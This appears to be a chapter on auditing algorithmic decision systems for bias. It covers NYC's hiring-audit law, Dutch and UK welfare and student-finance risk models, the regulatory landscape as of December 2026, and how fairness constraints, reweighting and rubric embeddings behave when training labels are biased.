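For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but everyone in the top tenth is a man. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth will interview no women.

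Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex.

The group data were often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants without this information than with it. The law requires auditors to report the number of people they left out, which allowed Gerchick and colleagues to calculate limits:

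selected / (known + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%. The audit will report an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and its impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, that share would be 28%.

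The option to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data mostly affected Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

Auditors may use invented "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

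### Bias that disappears in the average

The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers and many kinds of job. Pooling can hide bias even if every figure is correct. Suppose a tool advances 50% of group A and 70% of group B for warehouse jobs, but 70% of group A and 50% of group B for finance jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 60% and an impact ratio of 1. Within each job, the disadvantaged group's ratio is 0.71.

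*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. The applicants played online games made by the company pymetrics, whose models then recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they predate the New York law.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
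|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

The last column gives the share of positions where the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The pooled ratios would not prompt scrutiny, but about 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with an adverse impact on Black people. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

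Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results and found no ratio low enough to cause concern. The company also tries to remove bias from each model before employers use it by constraining how the model is trained, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done this for seven models. But a model that selects groups at equal rates in its training data may not do so among later job applicants.

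The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like people the employer has already hired. Bommasani and colleagues did not study whether those people are the best at the job, and the New York law does not require auditors to check.

The law also does not cover anything before or after the tool's decision. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined five years of decisions in a partly automated hiring system at a public employment agency. Men and women did about equally well overall, but there were substantial disparities at individual stages.

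### Who published and who checked

Researchers searched for audits by 267 employers and found 14 reports and 12 of the required notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and the employer decides whether the tool does either.

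Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in a lawsuit. The researchers suggested that lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing such evidence. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look better than they are.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the DCWP.

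According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these audits.) The DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its complaint records will therefore have the same weakness as the police records in Bogotá, since a low count may mean few violations or little reporting.

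The city has since given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that a new commissioner was pursuing tougher enforcement and that algorithmic decisions were among his priorities.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from home get about €200 a month more in grant money, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a formula to help decide whose living arrangements to check. The formula gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and students who lived near their parents. It did not use machine learning, and migration background was not an input.

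After journalists reported that investigators mostly targeted students with a migration background, the education minister stopped use of the formula and commissioned a review from the accounting firm PwC. The review confirmed indirect discrimination, but the evidence about students' backgrounds still came from surnames and personal judgments. Statistics Netherlands, which has access to population registers, then provided official figures on students' origins.

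Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used these figures with data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. They compared the shares of students with and without a non-European migration background whom the formula classed as high risk. The formula put students with this background at a disadvantage because its criteria were related to migration background.

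Because this comparison uses only selection rates, it doesn't rely on DUO's records of misuse, which depended on whom its investigators had checked. It therefore can't show whether the three criteria predicted misuse. EU law put the burden of justifying the criteria on DUO, and Holstege and colleagues write that the formula lacked justification.

They also tested a method for auditors who have no data on ethnic origin. The program repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for those with unusually high risk scores. It found a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents, and the official figures showed that this matched the disadvantaged group. But type of education, age and distance from parents were the formula's own inputs, so it isn't surprising that the program found the people the formula had targeted. The cluster alone would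 not have shown that these students were more likely to have a migration background.

The formula was only part of the problem, because DUO's investigators decided which of the selected students to visit. Students of non-European descent got more visits even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). An audit of the scores alone would have missed this, much as an audit of Kentucky's bail scores would miss how judges depart from them.

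The visits also produced unreliable findings. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases over repayment, and that students won a quarter of them. If DUO had trained a model on its investigators' findings, some of the training labels would have been wrong.

The government apologized in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO switched to random checks, which also let it reliably estimate for the first time how common misuse is in each group. A state commission set up after the childcare benefits scandal advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

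### Amsterdam's welfare applications

Amsterdam tried to avoid such a scandal by testing its Smart Check model for bias before using it. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points and was trained on historical data.

When early tests showed bias, the city reweighted the model's training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems in 30 of 100 files from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. If each problem file counts as 1.5 files in A and 0.75 in B, both groups have the equivalent of 45 problem files. The developers adjust the weights of the other files so that each group still totals 100. A model trained on the weighted data is then less likely to associate membership in B with problems.

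Reweighting equalizes only the groups that the developers choose, and only in the old files. It doesn't correct a file in which an investigator wrongly found a problem, and it doesn't guarantee equal treatment of new applicants, who may differ from earlier ones.

In the register, the city argued that the revised model treated people more equally than the city's existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. It also expected the model to choose cases better than its staff did. The city then piloted the model on real applications. According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city dropped the system.

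Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data from the pilot. In an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, they reported that the city itself had found the system neither fair nor effective enough.

The pilot is good evidence that tests on historical data can't replace a trial on current applicants. It shows less clearly that Amsterdam's applicants are better off without the model, because city staff still have to decide whom to investigate. If the city's earlier comparison was right, staff treated some groups less equally than the model did. A fair test of dropping the model would measure staff's current choices the same way.

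Amsterdam checked its welfare fraud model for bias. Rotterdam, by contrast, told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

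### Benefit advances in the United Kingdom

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for staff to review. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of the model through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported that the assessment showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

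DWP has since published an assessment itself, the *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025). In it, officials consider the statistical results together with other factors, such as the amount of fraud and the delays that claimants face, to judge whether the model remains "reasonable and proportionate". This test is broader than New York's because it covers whether the purpose justifies the burden. But the department both runs the model and makes that judgment.

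The benefits of the model seem modest. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimated that fraud and error made up between zero and £60 million of this. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. The department replied that its wider improvements had indirectly prevented much more fraud. It did not say how much the model cost to develop and run.

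The savings figure also leaves out honest claimants who waited longer because the model flagged them. Even a few days' delay can matter to them, since people usually ask for an advance because they have no money set aside. An auditor would need to know how many flagged requests staff approved in each group, and how long those claimants waited.

### The law in December 2026

The table shows which parts of a decision the main rules reach.

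| Rule | Status | Data and inputs | Choice of outcome | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies to hiring, credit and similar uses from December 2, 2027 | Yes | Partly | Bias checks, but no set measure |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | No | No | Impact ratios for race and sex |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | No duty to prevent bias | No duty to prevent bias | No annual assessment |
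| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force | Bans ZIP codes as proxies | No | Bans discriminatory effects, but requires no audit |
| US employment law, Title VII | In force, with little federal enforcement of disparate impact | If someone sues | If someone sues | If someone sues |
| US credit rules, Regulation B | Disparate impact removed on July 21, 2026 | No | No | No |

Of the requirements covered here, the EU's AI Act addresses the earliest stages of a system's development. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine how their data were collected and for what original purpose, how people labeled them, and what gaps they contain. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. In the health-cost case, the provider would have had to state that it was using spending as a measure of medical need. But the Act does not require providers to choose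 a better outcome to predict, and Holstege and colleagues describe its obligations as mostly self-regulatory.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 regulation that widened the permission to use ethnic data for bias testing also postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They start to apply to AI built into regulated products in 2028.

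The Act may not cover formulas as simple as DUO's. Holstege and colleagues write that the Act prohibits this type of profiling, but its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. General discrimination law applies whether or not the Act does.

In April 2024, several US federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that unrepresentative data and flawed design assumptions could lead to unlawful discrimination. But in April 2025, a presidential order told agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability, which covers indirect discrimination.

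The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the order to lending by revising Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine when supervising lenders and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Biased credit files or a badly chosen label would rarely produce such evidence.

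Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed. Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. Lenders have reason to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

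In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so a presidential order cannot repeal it, and job applicants can still sue. An applicant starts by showing a difference in results, but can also challenge the choices that led to it. The employer then has to show that the practice is necessary for the job, and the applicant can respond that another practice would serve as well with less harm. The alternative could be training the tool to predict a different outcome.

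The best-known current case is against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black job-seeker, says companies using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies discriminating. The judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it screens applicants on its clients' behalf, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. The ruling does not release the clients from liability.

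Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The new law drops both duties but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

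Illinois has one of the few American rules about a specific input. Its employment law bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, a provision that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, describes as an explicit warning. An auditor can check compliance just by looking at the list of inputs. But an employer can comply and still use other proxies, such as commuting distance or the name of an applicant's school.

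## Choosing a remedy

Most of these rules require organizations to measure or disclose bias but let them choose how to fix it. An organization that finds bias can collect better data, adjust the model, change the decision rule or withdraw the system.

| Remedy | Faults it can cure | Main cost | Sign that it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Missing records, biased labels, faulty inputs | Money, time and privacy | People with equal scores have equal need or risk, judged by an independent outcome |
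| Adjusting the model | Label or input bias whose form is known | Harm if the assumed form is wrong | Better predictions for a small sample with trusted labels |
| Changing the decision rule | A harmful objective, threshold or action | Less of whatever the old rule achieved | Smaller disparities in the treatment people receive |
| Withdrawing the system | An unjustified purpose, or no usable label | Loss of any benefits, more staff discretion | Staff treat groups more equally than the system did |

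More data is the obvious remedy when a model was trained on too few examples of a group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a test in which leading speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because the training data included too few recordings of Black speakers. Developers can check whether adding data worked by comparing the groups' error rates, since there is little reason to expect one group's speech to be harder to transcribe. Other data problems require a new label, as in the health-cost algorithm, or random checks.

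Making a model more accurate won't remove bias that comes from its objective. The IRS would have audited Black claimants more often than others even if it had predicted overclaimed credits perfectly. Changing the cut-off doesn't correct a biased score, either. If a hospital's score understates one group's needs, a lower cut-off will admit more patients from every group, but patients in that group will still have to be sicker than others to get in.

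### When a fairness constraint repairs biased records

Adjusting the model is attractive because it may not require new data. One method is to add a fairness constraint, a condition the model must meet while being as accurate as possible. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the model to select the same share of qualified people in every group. Developers usually have to check this against the training records, which may be biased.

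*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that this constraint can nevertheless produce the best possible model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found in simulations that the constraint fails when the label is biased. Both results can be true because they apply to different kinds of bias.

Suppose a company gives 200 people from each of two groups a trial period. In each group, 100 people have strong résumés, and 80 of them are good workers. The other 100 have weak résumés, and 20 of them are good workers. The best rule is to hire everyone with a strong résumé. Managers rate group A correctly but wrongly mark down 40 of the 100 good workers in group B. The table shows two ways this could happen.

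| Recorded good workers | Group A | Group B, marked down at random | Group B, mostly weak résumés marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong résumés | 80 | 48 | 60 |
| Weak résumés | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Share with strong résumés | 80% | 80% | 100% |

If managers mark people down at random, a model that knows each person's group and has no constraint will reject everyone in B, because even among those with strong résumés, fewer than half have a good rating. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. Under it, a model that rejects everyone in B would also have to reject everyone in A, which would contradict 160 of the 400 ratings. The best rule meets the constraint, because it selects 80% of the recorded good workers in both groups, and it contradicts only 104 ratings. The company therefore gets the best rule without having to know that the ratings were biased.

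In the last column, managers have marked down all 20 of B's good workers with weak résumés and 20 of the 80 with strong ones. A model without a constraint would now find the best rule, but that rule violates equal opportunity because it selects 100% of the recorded good workers in B and 80% in A. The most accurate way to comply is to hire all 100 people with strong résumés in A but only 80 of the 100 in B. The constraint has created a disadvantage for B, yet an auditor using the same ratings would find that the model treats the groups equally.

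Blum and Stangl's proof covers the first kind of bias. They assume that the best rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, which means that the groups have the same true rate of good workers. Labeling errors must affect good workers in B at random. Write *r* for B's share of the population, *η* for the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong, and *ν* for the share of good workers in B whom the managers mark down. Equal opportunity then recovers the best rule if

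(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

In the example, *r* is 0.5, *η* is 0.2 and *ν* is 0.4, so the left side is 0.28. The condition ensures that rejecting everyone isn't the most accurate way to satisfy the constraint. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for any *ν* below 1.

Other constraints can fail under the same conditions. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. When workers are marked down at random, the best rule selects 20% of the recorded bad workers in A (20 of 100) and 37% in B (52 of 140), so equalized odds rules it out.

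Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are qualified, and the model can identify them perfectly, but half of the qualified people in B are missing from the data. Selecting only the qualified people then means selecting half of the people in the data from A but only a third of those from B.

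Reweighting, the method Amsterdam tried, can fail when two kinds of bias occur together. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the file, and raters have marked half of the qualified people as unqualified. The file then labels 50 of 200 people as qualified, which matches the true rate of 25%. Reweighting to match that rate changes nothing, and half of the qualified people still have the wrong label.

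In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extend the proof to more kinds of data and identify when demographic parity also succeeds. They show that equal opportunity eventually fails if the same bias acts on the data repeatedly and some of B's unqualified people also go missing each time. They also warn that such simple models cannot faithfully represent bias with complex historical and social causes.

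### When leaving out the group variable works

One simulation modeled bank loans. Men and women were equally creditworthy, but clerks were more lenient with men who paid late, so the records made women look less reliable. This mostly affected women near the line between good and bad borrowers, so the errors were not random. Equal opportunity and the other fairness constraints that used the recorded label failed when the researchers tested them against true creditworthiness.

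Leaving out gender worked because the other inputs were accurate and unrelated to gender, so the model could not learn that clerks treated women differently. Leaving out group membership would work for the hiring company too. With random marking down, 128 of the 200 people with strong résumés have a good rating, as do 32 of the 200 with weak ones, so a model trained without group membership will hire everyone with a strong résumé. In the other case the numbers are 140 and 20, and the model learns the same rule.

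This solution works only if the same rule is right for both groups. Blum and Stangl exclude that case because a developer could then train the model on group A's unbiased data. Their constraint is meant for groups that need different rules, for example because the same test score means something different in each.

In another simulation, the researchers made college applicants' test scores understate one group's ability. A model that included each applicant's group could correct for this, but leaving the group out made the model less accurate and unfair by every measure they used. When past disadvantage had lowered a group's actual skills, leaving out the group variable had no effect, because the test scores already reflected the difference.

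Demographic parity also worked in the loan simulation, but only because the clerks were equally strict with all women. In a variation, they were stricter with low-paid women and more lenient with high-paid women. Demographic parity then equalized approval rates but barely improved the other measures of fairness. Leaving out gender still worked in this variation.

A developer can't tell from the biased ratings alone which of these situations applies. The hiring company could ask a second manager to rate a random sample of people in B without seeing their names or earlier ratings. If the two managers disagree equally often about good workers with strong and weak résumés, the errors may be random. The second manager would need to judge their actual work, because a rating based on the résumé could repeat the first manager's prejudice.

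### Describing applicants by stated criteria

A developer can also limit what the model learns from biased decisions. Models that read applications often use text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a document's content. These capture much more than an applicant's qualifications. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) replace these embeddings with scores on criteria that experts consider relevant.

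The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each of which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and then added bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5.

A model trained on ordinary embeddings learned this bias, even though the researchers had not given it gender as an input. When they changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application, the predicted advantage of appearing male was approximately

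−0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912

With *b* = 1, men's advantage is about 1.15 points. The factor 0.912 reflects how strongly the embeddings revealed gender. The −0.67 means that the model favored women when the scores had no added bias. Isley and colleagues think this happened because the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications and gender partly served as a proxy for them. At the highest level of bias, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants, and the average true score of the top 20% also fell.

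The researchers then worked with admissions staff to develop 396 measures: 335 of academic performance, 39 of recommendation letters, 14 of essays and 8 of work history. Language models scored every application on these measures. Changing the signs of gender now made virtually no difference to a model's predictions. At every level of added bias, the top 20% had a better gender balance and higher true scores than under the other methods the researchers compared, which included hiding signs of gender before creating the embeddings.

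A model that used both the criteria and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better but the true scores worse. This fits Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that an extra input can do harm when the label is biased. Developers can use the criteria to decide which inputs to keep.

The test conditions favored the method, though. The added bias depended only on gender, while real prejudice may also attach to particular activities. If women do more public service and raters undervalue women, the model may give public service too little weight, and a list of criteria can't prevent that. The test also treated the officers' original scores as correct, and staff from the same program had helped choose the criteria. Developing a good list takes time and expertise. The method also excludes group membership, which can be useful information in medicine.

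### Writing down how the records became biased

Another approach is to state the suspected bias and build it into the training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) does this with a programming language that combines logical rules and probabilities. For the hiring company, a rule could state that managers give a good worker in B a bad rating 40% of the time. The model predicts who is actually good, the program applies the rule to that prediction, and training compares the result with the managers' ratings. If 80 of 100 workers in B are actually good, the rule gives 48 good ratings, which matches the records.

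The researchers tested the method on data about 856 students, which included their real exam results and predictions of who would pass. The predictions came from annotators whom researchers in an earlier study had primed against male students. When trained on these biased predictions, the method predicted the real results better than the other corrections did, though less well than a model trained on the real results. When the researchers evaluated the methods against the biased predictions instead, the other corrections wrongly appeared better.

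This approach lets a critic read the assumption and dispute it. But the 40% has to come from background knowledge or a sample with trusted labels. The biased ratings alone cannot safely supply it, because a high true rate with a lot of bias can produce the same ratings as a lower true rate with less bias. In simulations, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

### Whether constraints help the people they are meant to protect

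Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that common fairness constraints can leave every group worse off. In their diabetes example, the screening threshold of 1.5% risk would select 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group instead, doctors would have to lower the threshold for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some white patients would get tests whose drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would benefit them. Equalizing the share of diabetes cases missed causes similar harm.

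Leaving out race also has drawbacks for both groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get one that isn't worthwhile.

One reply is that some constraints matter for their own sake. A person may consider it wrong to treat patients differently because of race, even if doing so improves their health on average. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this view is defensible but want its supporters to acknowledge that it can mean worse average health for patients.

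A better reply is that the argument depends on accurate labels. Everyone in the diabetes survey had a blood test, so the researchers could tell who would benefit from screening. The hiring company has only its managers' ratings, which may make rejecting everyone in B look like the most accurate choice. If the ratings are misleading in this way, a constraint can improve decisions for both the company and the applicants.

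This reply does not justify equal screening rates for diabetes, because the actual risk differs between the groups. It is more persuasive for offenses that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Blum and Stangl use this example to defend their assumption of equal true rates. The dispute therefore often depends on whether a recorded difference between groups is real.

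Even with accurate predictions, someone must choose how to divide scarce resources. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with a budget for rides to court, where Black residents live farther away on average and their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gets 730 more people to court but gives Black residents only about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides gets 710 more people to court. Of 144 Americans surveyed, 19% preferred the most efficient plan, and the most popular choice was an equal split. A city could reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances to split the rides equally, but it should make that choice openly.

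### The case for not automating

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan question whether programs should make decisions about people by predicting their futures at all. They argue that these programs often fail to deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness their developers promise, that redesigning them rarely solves the problem, and that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it.

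Some of the failures covered earlier support this view, such as the pneumonia model whose accurate predictions could have endangered patients with asthma. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a more limited check. Before building a model, developers would answer questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data are suitable, and document their answers.

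The main objection to withdrawing a system, as Amsterdam did, is that the people who replace it will use the same records. Caseworkers read files with the same arrests and missing diagnoses as the model's data, and they may add their own prejudices, like those found among employers in correspondence tests.

Officials can look for information that isn't in an applicant's file, and applicants can question them about their reasons. A single model can also repeat the same mistake for everyone, while different officials make different mistakes. However, an auditor can run thousands of altered applications through a model, which is much harder to do with officials. Neither option is fairer in general, so an organization should test both its officials' decisions and the model's before choosing between them.

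Sometimes a third option is to act without predictions. The Dutch student finance agency replaced its risk formula with random checks, which don't require anyone to judge who looks suspicious. An agency that offers help could give it to everyone who qualifies, if it can afford to. If an action would be unjustified even with perfect predictions, the agency should stop taking it, whether a program or an official makes the decision.
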